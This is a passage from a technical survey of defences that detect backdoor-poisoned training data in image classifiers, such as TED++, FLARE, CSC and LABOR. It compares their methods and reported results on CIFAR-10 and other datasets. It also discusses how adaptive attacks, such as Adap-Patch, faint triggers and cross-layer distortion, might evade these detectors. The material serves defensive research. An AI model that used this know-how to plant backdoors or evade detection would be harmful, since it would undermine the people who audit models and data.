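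SAGE needs far fewer verified images, but the count of 22 excludes those inspected while searching for the two poisoned ones. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, 1% of the training images were poisoned, so a defender checking at random would have to inspect about 200 to come across two. The defender might also fail to recognise them: Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images whose labels were correct. At that rate, identifying two would take about 1,400 inspections. SAGE is more practical if an investigation of an earlier incident has already found some poisoned images.

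The same study raises doubts about whether the clean references are clean, since inspectors who miss most of the poison may approve it. It also found that five other defences broke down when less than 1% of their supposedly clean data was poisoned. By contrast, SCAn still found the target class when up to 17% of the clean set was poisoned, and Beatrix remained effective with up to five poisoned images among the 30 for each class. Han and colleagues did not test SAGE with poison among its clean examples. With only two clean images per class, one poisoned image would replace half of the benign evidence for that class.

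How the defender chooses the clean images can matter as much as their number. SAGE removed about 200 benign images when Han and colleagues took two clean images from each class, but between 1,500 and 2,200 when they picked the clean images at random. If a class has no clean example, nothing nearby counts towards keeping its benign images.

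## Experiments that follow structure across layers, subspaces and training time

Most of the detectors described so far examine a network once, after training, at a single layer. They can succeed only if poisoned and benign samples are still separate at that layer. SPECTRE failed to detect some pixel attacks, and Hayase and colleagues suspected that the two groups had already merged at an earlier layer.

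The depth at which the groups separate depends on the attack. In *FLARE*'s plots, an all-to-all patch attack was visible mainly before the deep layers. An untargeted version, in which the attacker gave each poisoned sample a random label, was also visible in the shallow and middle layers.

All-to-all attacks leave a different trace partly because they require the network to learn something harder. An aeroplane and a car that both carry the trigger need different labels, so the network must still recognise the object. In an all-to-one attack, which has a single target class, the trigger alone determines the label and the network can ignore the rest of the image.

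Training curves for the first ten epochs (passes through the training data) support this explanation. With a single target class, a patch attack and an image-warping attack quickly approached a 100% success rate. With all-to-all labels, the success rate stayed below the accuracy on clean images, and with random labels it was sometimes close to zero. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence a prediction, show a similar difference. For the all-to-one patch attack, the marked region was small and centred on the trigger, but for the other attacks it spread into the ordinary content of the image.

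### TED

In *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier detectors for assuming that distances in some space separate normal samples from malicious ones. They built SSDT, a source-specific attack whose trigger changes from image to image, to violate that assumption. Their detector, TED, uses the order of a sample's neighbours instead of raw distances and follows that order through the network.

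TED starts with a trained network and a clean reference set. For an input x, let c be the class the network predicts. At each layer ℓ, the defender sorts all the reference samples by their distance from x in that layer's feature space and records the position of the first one that belongs to c:

R_ℓ(x) = min{k : the k-th nearest reference sample belongs to class c}.

A network with L layers therefore gives each input a sequence of L ranks. A benign photograph of a bird might have the ranks 3, 1, 1, 1, because other birds are among its nearest neighbours from the early layers on. A triggered photograph of an aeroplane that the network classifies as a bird might have the ranks 9, 12, 4, 1. Both inputs have rank 1 at the last layer, so a test at that layer alone would not distinguish them.

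Ranks make it easier to compare layers whose activations have very different scales. Doubling every distance at one layer changes none of the ranks.

To identify unusual sequences, the defender then uses principal component analysis to find the few directions that account for most of the variation among the clean samples' sequences. The defender computes a reconstruction R̂(x) of each new sequence R(x) from those directions alone and measures the squared error, ‖R(x) − R̂(x)‖². An input is suspicious if its error exceeds a cut-off chosen using the clean samples.

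### TED++

*TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies a weakness in this approach. A rank depends on which reference sample is nearest but not on how near it is. Suppose that, at some layer, two reference birds lie at (0, 0) and (1, 0) and two reference aeroplanes at (−5, 0) and (−6, 0). A poisoned sample at (1, 20) is at least 20 units from all four and at most 21.2. The nearest is still a bird, so if the network predicts "bird", the sample gets the best possible rank. The problem is worse in high-dimensional spaces, where the nearest and farthest references are often at similar distances.

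Le and colleagues observed this pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-10 under the Trojan attack, which computes its trigger from a neural network. In early layers, the poisoned inputs lay among the benign ones. They then moved away from the benign region and finally returned to it. Even when most of them were outside it, they still had the best rank.

TED++ assumes that each class's benign samples lie near a submanifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the surrounding feature space. It places a tube around this surface at every layer. Activations inside the tube keep their ordinary rank, while those outside get the worst possible rank, which equals the number of samples in the whole reference set. In the example, where neighbouring references of the same class are 1 apart, a tube of radius 1 would change the poisoned sample's rank from 1 to 4.

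The defender cannot observe the surface and must estimate the tube's radius from a few clean samples. For each class, TED++ takes the half (rounded up) of that class's reference samples nearest to the input and finds the largest distance between any two of them. The radius is the largest of these distances, so one widely scattered class can widen the tube for all the others.

This formula does not work with only two clean samples per class, because half of two is one and the radius would be zero. Elsewhere, Le and colleagues describe measuring from the nearest clean sample to its own neighbours, which avoids the problem. Their experiments with two samples presumably used that version.

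#### Results with few clean samples

Le and colleagues tested both methods against nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Clean samples per class | CIFAR-10, TED | CIFAR-10, TED++ | Traffic signs, TED | Traffic signs, TED++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
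| 2 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

TED++ improves on TED most when clean samples are scarce, but not against every attack. On traffic signs with two clean samples per class, TED scored higher than TED++ against four of the nine attacks. Against SSDT, the attack that Mo and colleagues designed, TED scored higher on traffic signs at every reference-set size.

Differences of a few hundredths between these scores on a single attack may also be due to chance. All the CIFAR-10 values are multiples of 0.0004, as they would be if each test compared 50 poisoned inputs with 50 benign ones. With so few inputs, an AUROC near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.02. The gap between 0.69 and 0.95 is far too large to be due to chance.

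Both methods performed worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. With five clean samples per class, the average AUROC across four attacks was 0.69 for TED and 0.89 for TED++. A competing method, IBD-PSC, scales up parameters inside the network and checks whether the network's prediction stays the same. It beat TED++ on three of the four attacks but scored only 0.34 against SSDT.

If the network predicts a class with no clean samples, TED++ substitutes the most probable class that has them. With 40% of the classes missing from the reference set, its average AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.97 to 0.88.

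#### Attackers who adapt

Qi and colleagues designed two of the nine attacks, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, to suppress latent separability. Like TaCT, Adap-Patch adds correctly labelled cover samples that carry the trigger. With five clean samples per class on CIFAR-10, TED++ reached an AUROC of 0.996 against Adap-Patch and 0.931 against Adap-Blend. Le and colleagues conclude that these attacks leave the separation in place in most layers, and that poisoned and benign inputs inherently take different paths through a network.

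The experiments support the narrower conclusion that poison hidden at one layer may still be visible at others. They do not test an attacker who tries to imitate benign behaviour at all layers at once. *TED-LaST* (2025) warns that attacks that adaptively distort representations across layers can defeat TED. Tubes may make such attacks harder, but Le and colleagues did not build an attack against tubes.

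#### From inputs to training data

TED and TED++ screen inputs to a model that is already trained. A defender could calculate the same ranks for training samples, but accuracy might differ because the network has already fitted them. Four of the nine attacks in the comparison also require the attacker to control training, which goes beyond data poisoning.

### FLARE

FLARE uses all the layers to find poison in the training set, and it needs no clean reference set. It clusters the whole dataset at once, whereas Activation Clustering clusters one class at a time. The poisoned fraction of the target class therefore matters less, because poison that makes up most of that class can still be a small minority of the whole dataset.

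#### Building the representation

The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records the activations of every convolutional layer. FLARE relies on batch normalisation, a standard component that stores the mean μ and variance σ² of each channel's activations. It converts each activation a into a normal density:

P(a) = exp(−(a − μ)² / 2σ²) / √(2πσ²).

The formula printed in the paper omits the square on (a − μ). Without it, unusually low activations would get large values, which contradicts the description of the method. With the square, unusually high and low activations both get values close to zero. If μ = 0 and σ = 1, an activation of 0 gives 0.40, and an activation of 4 or −4 gives about 0.0001.

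For each channel, FLARE keeps only the smallest value over all positions in the image, so a trigger in one corner can affect the result even if the channel behaves normally everywhere else. FLARE then joins these minimums across all channels and layers into one long vector per sample. Keeping only one minimum per layer instead reduced the true positive rate against a patch attack from 100% to 94.9%, and to about 90% for the attack's all-to-all and untargeted versions.

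#### Clustering and stability

FLARE reduces the vectors with UMAP and clusters them with HDBSCAN, a relative of the DBSCAN algorithm in CCA-UD. DBSCAN finds dense groups at one fixed distance, while HDBSCAN examines a range of distances. Imagine linking all samples that lie within a distance d of one another and then gradually reducing d. A large group eventually breaks into smaller ones, which break up in turn. The result is a tree of clusters, indexed by the density level

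λ = 1/d.

FLARE cuts the tree at its first split, which produces two clusters. It defines the stability of a cluster as

κ = λ_end − λ_start,

where λ_start is the density level at which the cluster appears and λ_end is the level just before it divides. The more stable cluster is the one FLARE flags as poison.

HDBSCAN ordinarily sums a similar quantity over all the samples in a cluster, which favours large clusters. Suppose 5,000 poisoned samples form a cluster from λ = 2 to λ = 10, 45,000 benign samples form another from λ = 2 to λ = 4, and no samples leave early. The sum is then 40,000 for the poisoned cluster and 90,000 for the benign one. FLARE's measure gives 8 and 2 respectively, so cluster size no longer determines which scores higher.

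#### Choosing a subspace

The deepest layers distinguish the classes most clearly, so benign images of birds, cats and trucks tend to form separate clusters there. The first split in the tree might then separate birds from everything else. FLARE tries to avoid this by finding a subspace in which the benign samples form a single cluster.

FLARE begins with the features from all layers and examines the larger of the two clusters. If that cluster's stability exceeds 0.02, FLARE accepts the subspace. Otherwise, it follows the larger branch a few levels further down the tree and applies the same test. If none of these clusters passes, it discards the last layer's features and starts again. In one ablation, the false positive rate was 20.15% without this step and 0.00% with it.

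A threshold that is too high can make FLARE choose the wrong subspace and flag many benign images. At any value from 0.01 to 0.03, FLARE worked almost perfectly against all five attacks in its designers' test. At 0.04, it also flagged 33.9% of the benign images in a clean-label attack, and at 0.05 it flagged 40.7% in an all-to-all patch attack. A defender could not use the TPR and FPR to notice that the threshold was too high, because calculating them requires knowing which images are poisoned.

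#### Which group should be more stable?

FLARE assumes that poisoned samples are the more consistent group because they share a trigger, whereas TED assumes that benign samples are.

Both expectations can be correct because they concern different comparisons. TED follows a sample from layer to layer and compares it with benign samples of its predicted class. A benign bird should remain near other birds, while a marked aeroplane may move from near aeroplanes to near birds. FLARE pools all the classes and measures how tightly a group holds together at increasing densities. Thousands of images with the same grey pixel may form a tighter group than birds, cats and trucks combined.

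Within a single class, the benign group could easily be the more compact one. Suppose the bird class contains ordinary birds and poisoned images from nine other classes, mislabelled as birds. If the trigger is faint and the network still represents each object's true class, the poisoned images may scatter while the birds stay together. A method that assumes the poisoned group is more stable would then flag the ordinary birds.

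FLARE can also fail in pooled data if some benign images are nearly identical, such as consecutive frames from one video or product photographs with the same background. These images would form a dense cluster that persists across many density levels, which is the pattern FLARE uses to identify poison. CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet may contain fewer such groups than data collected from the web or from a factory camera.

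However, poisoned images with different triggers are not necessarily scattered in latent space. FLARE found all the poisoned images in an all-to-one Input-Aware attack, which gives each image its own trigger. The network may have responded similarly to these triggers even though they looked different.

#### Detection results

The main experiments poisoned 10% of the training data and covered 22 combinations of attack and labelling on CIFAR-10. The table compares FLARE with Activation Clustering and Confusion Training, using average TPRs calculated from the published results.

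| Dataset and attack type | Number of attacks | FLARE, average TPR | FLARE, lowest TPR | FLARE, highest FPR | Activation Clustering, average TPR | Confusion Training, average TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all-to-one | 8 | 99.8% | 98.1% | 0.02% | 73.6% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-all | 7 | 99.3% | 95.8% | 0.27% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 7 | 96.6% | 80.5% | 0.10% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
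| Tiny ImageNet, all-to-one | 4 | 98.4% | 93.7% | 0.0% | 27.2% | 93.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, all-to-all | 3 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, untargeted | 3 | 100% | 100% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 0.2% |

The gap is widest for all-to-all and untargeted attacks, which leave no unpoisoned class for comparison. FLARE can still find a group of samples that share a trigger, whatever their labels. It did not need a strong backdoor on Tiny ImageNet, where it found at least 99.6% of the poisoned samples from all-to-all attacks with success rates of only 23–49%.

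On CIFAR-10, FLARE had the most difficulty with an untargeted attack that warps images slightly, missing about a fifth of the poisoned images. Even so, the attack's success rate was only 1.8% on a network retrained without the flagged images, compared with 2.5% on a network trained on clean data.

In other cases, success rates remained high after retraining because the trigger itself disrupted recognition, even without a backdoor. An untargeted attack that blends another picture into the image succeeded 63.6% of the time after filtering, but a network trained on clean data also misclassified the same triggered images 69.6% of the time.

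FLARE adds little computing time. Extracting and clustering the features took 180 seconds, compared with 1,365 seconds to train the network.

#### Where FLARE becomes less reliable

FLARE has no step for deciding that a dataset is clean. It always divides the data into two clusters and flags the more stable one. When the data was unpoisoned, it wrongly flagged only 0.01% of the images in CIFAR-10 but 2.89% in Tiny ImageNet, or about 2,900 out of 100,000.

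The FPR can also depend on the network. Against an untargeted patch attack, it was 0.00% with two of the architectures and 9.86% with the third, VGG-19. Against Adap-Patch at 10% poisoning, FLARE had a TPR of 92.1% and an FPR of 1.05%. That is a good result against an attack designed to hide poison, but it leaves about 400 of the 5,000 poisoned images in the data.

FLARE's designers also varied the poisoning rate from 2% to 10% for five attacks and report TPRs close to 100% throughout. The comparison by Yang and colleagues included rates as low as 0.1% and several different attacks, and FLARE's average TPR on CIFAR-10 was only 41%. When poisoned samples are rare, they may be too few to form one of the two clusters in the first split. FLARE would then compare two mostly benign clusters and flag one of them.

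Such a mistake could remove much of the dataset. It might explain why Han and colleagues found that networks retrained after FLARE classified only about half of clean images correctly, although they did not report which images FLARE had removed.

### Cluster Segregation Concealment

Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) follow the data through training instead of through layers. Their method, Cluster Segregation Concealment (CSC), relies on networks learning a trigger faster than they learn ordinary classes. If this happens, poisoned samples should form their own cluster while the benign classes are still mixed together.

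#### Finding clusters early

The defender trains a network as usual but pauses after each of the first ten epochs. At each pause, CSC computes every training sample's representation at the second-to-last layer, reduces the representations' dimensionality with t-SNE and groups them with DBSCAN. It adds all samples from suspicious clusters to a list. After ten epochs, CSC treats every sample on the list as poisoned, even if it was in a suspicious cluster only once.

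Shi and colleagues give two different rules for deciding which clusters are suspicious. In one passage, a cluster is suspicious if it is not the largest and contains either a single class or every class. In a later passage, they drop the condition on classes and treat every cluster except the largest as suspicious.

Both rules depend on the benign classes staying mixed. If a network separates ten benign classes into ten distinct clusters, either rule flags nine of them. Since the list keeps every sample added to it, one such epoch out of ten would ruin the result. The published detection results show no sign of this problem, but the paper does not explain what prevents it.

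#### Detection results

Shi and colleagues tested the detection step against ten attacks on CIFAR-10. They report precision (the share of flagged samples that are poisoned) and recall (the same as the TPR). The table gives results for six of the attacks.

| Attack | Activation Clustering, precision / recall | CSC, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 37.2% / 80.9% | 100% / 94.9% |
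| SIG (clean-label wave pattern) | 5.4% / 57.4% | 100% / 94.2% |
| LC (clean-label, altered images) | 1.2% / 14.3% | 100% / 99.3% |
| WaNet (warping) | 24.5% / 96.5% | 98.5% / 96.4% |
| Input-Aware (varying triggers) | 24.7% / 99.4% | 100% / 98.2% |
| Adap-Blend | 61.3% / 81.2% | 98.2% / 84.6% |

CSC's precision was at least 98.2% against all ten attacks, and its recall was at least 94.2% against all but Adap-Blend. The high precision is especially valuable because the defender would lose few benign images.

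These figures may be somewhat optimistic. DBSCAN needs a distance within which samples count as neighbours. Shi and colleagues chose 3 because it gave the best balance of precision and recall on CIFAR-10, but a real defender could not measure either. The best distance may also change between datasets, because t-SNE does not preserve the original distances between groups.

The tests also do not show how well CSC performs when the network learns the trigger slowly. In the training curves from *FLARE*, the network learned all-to-all and untargeted attacks later than ordinary classification. Shi and colleagues do not report separate detection results for these attacks, and they did not test an attacker who deliberately delays learning of the trigger, for example by making it fainter in the training images.

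#### Redirecting the backdoor

After 100 epochs of ordinary training, CSC assigns the flagged samples to a new class of their own instead of discarding them. It then retrains only the network's final linear layer for ten epochs. The earlier layers already respond strongly to the trigger, so the final layer can learn to connect that response to the new class instead of the attacker's target.

This can compensate for some missed poison. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, CSC missed about 5% of the poisoned images, yet the ASR fell to 0.0%. The missed images still linked the trigger to the target class, but roughly 19 times as many images linked it to the new class.

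Across the four datasets, average ASRs fell from 96–99% to at most 0.19%, while clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 94.7% to 94.4%. Redirecting also preserved accuracy better than unlearning, which trains a network to move away from its predictions on the flagged samples. Against SIG, accuracy was 95.7% after redirecting and 49.6% after unlearning. CSC took 35 minutes in total, compared with 29 for ordinary training.

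An attack counts as failed here, which lowers the ASR, if the network assigns a marked aeroplane to the new class, even though the network has not recognised the aeroplane. A user could treat the new class as a warning that the input may contain a trigger, but any benign image the network assigns to that class would then be a false alarm.

### Grouping samples by how they affect training

Training can also reveal groups in the data without relying on a fixed feature space. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) divides a dataset into subsets such that training on one does not improve performance on the others. For example, learning to recognise ordinary birds and learning that a grey pixel means "bird" do not help each other. The defence reduced the ASR to below 1% in 134 of 165 tests on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and lowered clean accuracy on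 CIFAR-10 by about 2%.

*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) applies a related idea to security data that an attacker has poisoned without changing the labels. The defender clusters the samples in the target class, then measures how models trained on some clusters perform on others. A model trained only on clean data should have a high loss on a poisoned cluster, because it has not learned the trigger. Poison was generally concentrated in small clusters. Training a separate model for each cluster takes a lot of compute, and some experiments produced more than 1,000 clusters, so the researchers looked for a more efficient procedure.

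*Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (2023) reports a TPR of at least 98.5% and an FPR of at most 1.3% against four attacks at high poisoning rates (5% to 30%). At 5%, four clustering algorithms gave almost the same results, which suggests that the features mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

### Comparing clusters between subspaces

TED and TED++ compare a sample's ranks at different layers but do not form clusters. FLARE clusters the data in several subspaces in turn but uses only the first that meets its stability threshold. CSC clusters the same data at ten points in training and combines the suspicious groups without checking whether they agree.

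A direct comparison would use the amount of agreement as evidence, such as the number of epochs at which a sample lands in a suspicious cluster. Suppose a benign sample has a 1% chance of landing in one at each of ten epochs, and the epochs are independent. CSC's rule, which requires only one appearance, would flag the sample with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. A rule that requires five appearances would almost never flag it.

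The stricter rule would also miss more poisoned samples. If a poisoned sample has a 60% chance of landing in a suspicious cluster at each epoch, CSC's rule would almost certainly flag it, while the five-appearance rule would flag it 83% of the time.

The same calculation applies to clusters from different subspaces, but independence is a poor assumption for the subspaces FLARE tries. Each one contains all the layers of the next, so a tight group of near-identical benign images could appear in every one. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the subspaces came from separate layers or separately trained networks, because the same benign group would be less likely to appear in all of them.

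## Controlled comparisons of feature spaces, training procedures and measures of success

FLARE, CSC and Activation Clustering use different features, clustering algorithms and rules for flagging samples, so any of these differences could explain why one method finds more poison than another. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) isolates the effect of the feature space by varying it while keeping the test and the data the same.

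### An attack that changes only labels

The experiments use FLIP, which mislabels 1,500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 without changing the images themselves. The trigger, a faint wave pattern, appears only in test images, so the false labels are the only evidence of the attack that a detector can find in the training data.

Dey and Islam tested the class pairs truck→deer, dog→cat, cat→dog and car→truck. For truck→deer, a network trained on the altered labels classified 99.7% of triggered trucks as deer. Its accuracy on clean images was 89.5%, compared with 92.6% for a network trained on correct labels. All attack success rates for FLIP count only triggered images from the source class, such as trucks in truck→deer.

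Most of the poisoned images carry the target label named in their pair, but some do not. In dog→cat, 1,499 of the 1,500 poisoned images are labeled "cat". In truck→deer, only 1,209 are labeled "deer", and the rest carry the labels of various other classes.

### Changing only the feature space

The simpler of the two main tests gives each image a score equal to the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that have a different label. For example, if an image of a dog is labelled "cat" and 18 of those neighbours have labels other than "cat", the image scores 0.9.

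The other test compares each image with class averages, or prototypes. Let f be the image's representation, scaled to length 1, and let μ_c be the average representation of the images labelled c, scaled in the same way. The score is

max over c of (f · μ_c) − f · μ_label,

where μ_label is the average for the label the image carries. An image that is most similar to its own class scores zero, and a mislabelled dog should score above zero because it resembles the average dog more than the average cat. The averages include the poisoned images, so a trimmed version recalculates each one after dropping the 20% of the class farthest from it.

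Dey and Islam ran both tests in four feature spaces. Two come from a small and a larger version of DINOv2, a public image encoder trained without labels on pictures from the web. Dey and Islam kept the encoder weights frozen, so the suspect labels could not influence the features. The third space is the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-32 classifier trained on the poisoned labels, and the fourth is the same layer of an identical network trained on the correct labels.

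The nearest-neighbour test on dog→cat had an AUROC of 0.546 with the poisoned network's features, barely above chance. It reached 0.967 with features from the small DINOv2 encoder and 0.995 with features from the network trained on correct labels.

The next table uses a stricter measure, the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). This is roughly the share of flagged images that are poisoned, averaged over cut-offs that catch more and more of the poison. A random ranking would score 0.03, since 3% of the images are poisoned.

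| Feature space | Neighbours, truck→deer | Neighbours, dog→cat | Trimmed prototypes, truck→deer | Trimmed prototypes, dog→cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, poisoned labels | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2, small | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2, larger | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-32, correct labels | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Switching from the poisoned network's feature space to any of the others made a bigger difference than switching tests. However, the gap between the two tests on DINOv2 is also large.

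#### What the clean-label control isolates

The poor results in the first row have two possible explanations. A classifier's features might be unsuited to finding false labels, or training on the false labels might have damaged those features. The fourth space comes from a control network with the same architecture and images but different labels, and its near-perfect results rule out the first explanation.

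This is probably because the poisoned network learned to treat the mislabelled dogs as cats, so their nearest neighbours are also cats and the false labels look right. Unlike an aeroplane with a grey pixel, a mislabelled dog has no mark that might distinguish it from the cats.

The control is not a defence, because a defender with correct labels would not need to look for false ones. It is also an easy test, since the control network has learned the correct label of every image it is used to check. None of the four spaces comes from a network trained on 1,500 random false labels. A comparison with such a network would show whether FLIP's labels do more damage than ordinary labelling mistakes.

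#### Tests that ignore labels

A frozen encoder does not help every detector. Within the "cat" class of dog→cat, Activation Clustering had an AUROC of 0.903 with the poisoned network's features and 0.122 with DINOv2's. This test looks for two groups in a class and does not measure whether each image resembles its label. Training on the poisoned data had evidently separated the dogs and cats into groups that k-means could find.

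With DINOv2, k-means split the class into parts of 47.7% and 52.3%. The AUROC of 0.122 is so far below 0.5 that the ranking must be informative in reverse, although Dey and Islam conclude that the split carries no information about the poison. Perhaps most of the mislabelled dogs were in the slightly larger cluster, together with the cats that look most like dogs, and the test treated the smaller cluster as suspicious.

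### What SPECTRE costs

FLIP (2023), co-written by Hayase, who had led the work on SPECTRE, recommended SPECTRE as a defence. It reported that a network retrained after filtering had a clean accuracy of 91.47% and an attack success rate of 1.7% on truck→deer. Dey and Islam reproduced this closely, with 90.94% and 0.97%, so a faulty reimplementation is unlikely to explain why SPECTRE did badly in their other tests.

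This result came from deleting the 20% of images with the highest SPECTRE scores in each class, 10,000 in all. The trimmed prototype test on DINOv2 deleted 2,981, about 6%. The defender can set that number without knowing how much of the data is poisoned, because it equals the number of images with a different label from more than half of their nearest neighbours. The table gives averages over three training runs.

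| Pair and defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| truck→deer, none | 0 | 89.47% | 99.73% |
| truck→deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.94% | 0.97% |
| truck→deer, trimmed prototypes | 2,981 | 92.23% | 0.20% |
| dog→cat, none | 0 | 89.33% | 94.67% |
| dog→cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.12% | 51.30% |
| dog→cat, trimmed prototypes | 2,728 | 91.88% | 24.30% |

A network trained on correct labels still classified 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats, so the dog→cat rate could not be expected to fall to zero. The corresponding figure for truck→deer was 0.1%.

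SPECTRE did poorly on dog→cat partly because it deleted fewer images than had been poisoned. The "cat" class grew to about 6,500 images, of which 1,499 were poisoned. Deleting 20% of the class removes about 1,300, so even a perfect ranking would have left about 200 poisoned images in the data.

Dey and Islam also counted how many benign images each detector would delete to catch 90% of the poison. On truck→deer, the prototype test deleted 69. SPECTRE, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, using the poisoned network's features, deleted 8,555, 8,630 and 11,145 respectively. The comparison is slightly unfair to SPECTRE because the cuts were made in coarse steps, and SPECTRE had already passed the 90% target at 20% per class, where it caught 96%. On dog→cat, SPECTRE and Spectral Signatures never reached 90%, even after deleting half of every class.

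A larger objection to the rule of cutting every class is that a defender can sometimes identify the target class. Dey and Islam say that no defender knows it, but SPECTRE has a step for choosing it, which Hayase and colleagues found worked whenever an attack was reasonably successful. When Dey and Islam gave SPECTRE the target class for dog→cat, it found 82.8% of the poison and deleted 1,739 benign images, close to the 2,082 that the prototype test deleted to find 90.0%. Knowing the target class would help less on truck→deer, because 291 of the poisoned images have labels other than "deer".

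How deletions are distributed across classes can change a detector's apparent accuracy by a factor of more than three. Dey and Islam first removed the 2,728 images with the highest SPECTRE scores in the whole dog→cat dataset and caught only 23.3% of the poison. SPECTRE's scores are not comparable between classes, and 2,372 of the deleted images were outside the "cat" class. When they removed the same number of images from within that class, they caught 80.5%.

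The frozen encoder also saves computing time, because the defender can filter the data before training anything. The whole procedure took 1.08 times as long as one ordinary training run. SPECTRE took twice as long as one run, because the defender has to train one network on the poisoned data before filtering and another afterwards.

### When a better score leaves a less safe model

Dey and Islam then compared detectors on the small DINOv2 features. They used each detector to delete the same number of images, then trained a new network on the rest. One of the detectors was Confident Learning, an established method that uses a classifier's predicted probabilities to find mislabelled data.

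| Pair and detector | AUROC | AUPRC | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog→cat, neighbours | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| dog→cat, neighbours weighted by similarity | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% |
| dog→cat, prototypes | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |
| dog→cat, trimmed prototypes | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |
| dog→cat, Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |

Confident Learning had a higher AUROC than trimmed prototypes, but the attack success rate remained 2.6 times as high as with trimmed prototypes. Its AUROC was also slightly higher on car→truck, at 0.961 against 0.959.

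AUROC can mislead in this way because it depends on the whole ranking, while the defender deletes only the top few per cent. Suppose a detector ranked 2,000 benign images above all 1,500 poisoned ones and the other 46,500 benign images below them. Its AUROC would be 0.959, the same as Confident Learning's, but deleting the top 2,000 images would remove no poisoned images.

Selecting by AUPRC, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, would have led to the better choice, the prototype tests. But attack success can differ greatly between methods with similar AUPRCs. On truck→deer, the attack succeeded on 8.6% of triggered trucks after the nearest-neighbour test (AUPRC 0.614) and on 51.3% after Confident Learning (AUPRC 0.584).

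Some of the reversals are too small to count as evidence. Weighting the neighbours by similarity raised the AUPRC on both pairs, and the ASR rose by about three percentage points. Both measures also rose on dog→cat when the prototypes were trimmed. These results appear to come from single runs, and the three runs behind the earlier 24.30% had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The gap between Confident Learning and the prototype tests is far too wide to be due to chance.

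Catching more of the poison also does not always help. In a harder version of the dog→cat attack, one test caught 28.4% of the poisoned images and another caught 45.0%, but the attack success rates after retraining differed by only about two percentage points because both tests left enough poison for the backdoor to survive.

#### Similar classes and other limits

The prototype test removed the backdoor on truck→deer but left an attack success rate of about 24% on each of the other three pairs. Dey and Islam suggest that this is because the classes in those pairs overlap more in DINOv2's feature space. For each pair, they counted the source images that have at least half of their nearest neighbours in the target class. The count was 0 for truck→deer, 72 for car→truck, 82 for cat→dog and 265 for dog→cat.

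The count does not predict how much of an attack will survive, since counts of 72 and 265 gave nearly the same result. It may indicate whether an attack can be removed completely, but only one of the four pairs had a count of zero. In CIFAR-10, 29 of the 90 ordered pairs have a count of zero. Computing the count requires correct labels, so a defender could not use it to check a suspect dataset.

All these results come from one dataset, one small network, one poisoning rate and one trigger. Dey and Islam also tried a second trigger, a patch in one corner of the image, but they draw no conclusions from it. It succeeded only 32.4% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the original work on FLIP, which put the patch in all four corners.

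CIFAR-10 is also a favourable dataset for DINOv2. A nearest-neighbour classifier using DINOv2 features identifies 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, because the encoder learned from web pictures of similar things. Both tests depend on images of the same class lying close together, which might not happen with medical scans or photographs from a factory. SAGE, whose feature extractor comes from CIFAR-100, depends on this too.

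### Clustering by content

*Just a little human intelligence feedback!* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces LABOR, which also keeps the labels out of the feature space. The defender uses MoCo to train an encoder on the suspect images instead of borrowing one. MoCo doesn't use labels and trains the encoder to place altered copies of the same image close together. The defender then divides the whole dataset into as many clusters as there are classes.

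A person names each cluster by looking at up to 20 of its members. If 80% of a cluster belongs to one class, a majority vote among 15 random members gives the right name 99.6% of the time. The defender also trains an ordinary classifier on the suspect labels and discards every sample whose predicted class differs from its cluster's name. A marked aeroplane should fall in the aeroplane cluster because it still looks like an aeroplane, while the classifier predicts "bird".

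LABOR needs no clean reference set. Naming the clusters takes at most 200 inspections for CIFAR-10, though it would take up to 4,000 for a dataset with 200 classes.

LABOR's main drawback is that it discards many benign samples. When CIFAR-10 contained 500 poisoned images, all marked with a white square, LABOR removed 5,253 images, at least 4,753 of them benign. Luo and colleagues attribute this to imperfect clustering, which put 82.5% of the images in the right group. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, where clustering was 70% accurate, LABOR removed 28,579 of the 100,000 images.

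| Dataset and attack | Poisoning rate | Images removed | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, white square | 1% | 5,253 | 99.7% | 11.7% | 93.0% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, image warping | 10% | 5,327 | 99.3% | 10.1% | 94.0% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-all | 10% | 4,732 | 61.8% | 9.6% | 93.9% | 93.3% |
| ImageNet subset, varying triggers | 10% | 28,579 | 93.3% | 12.4% | 85.1% | 83.7% |

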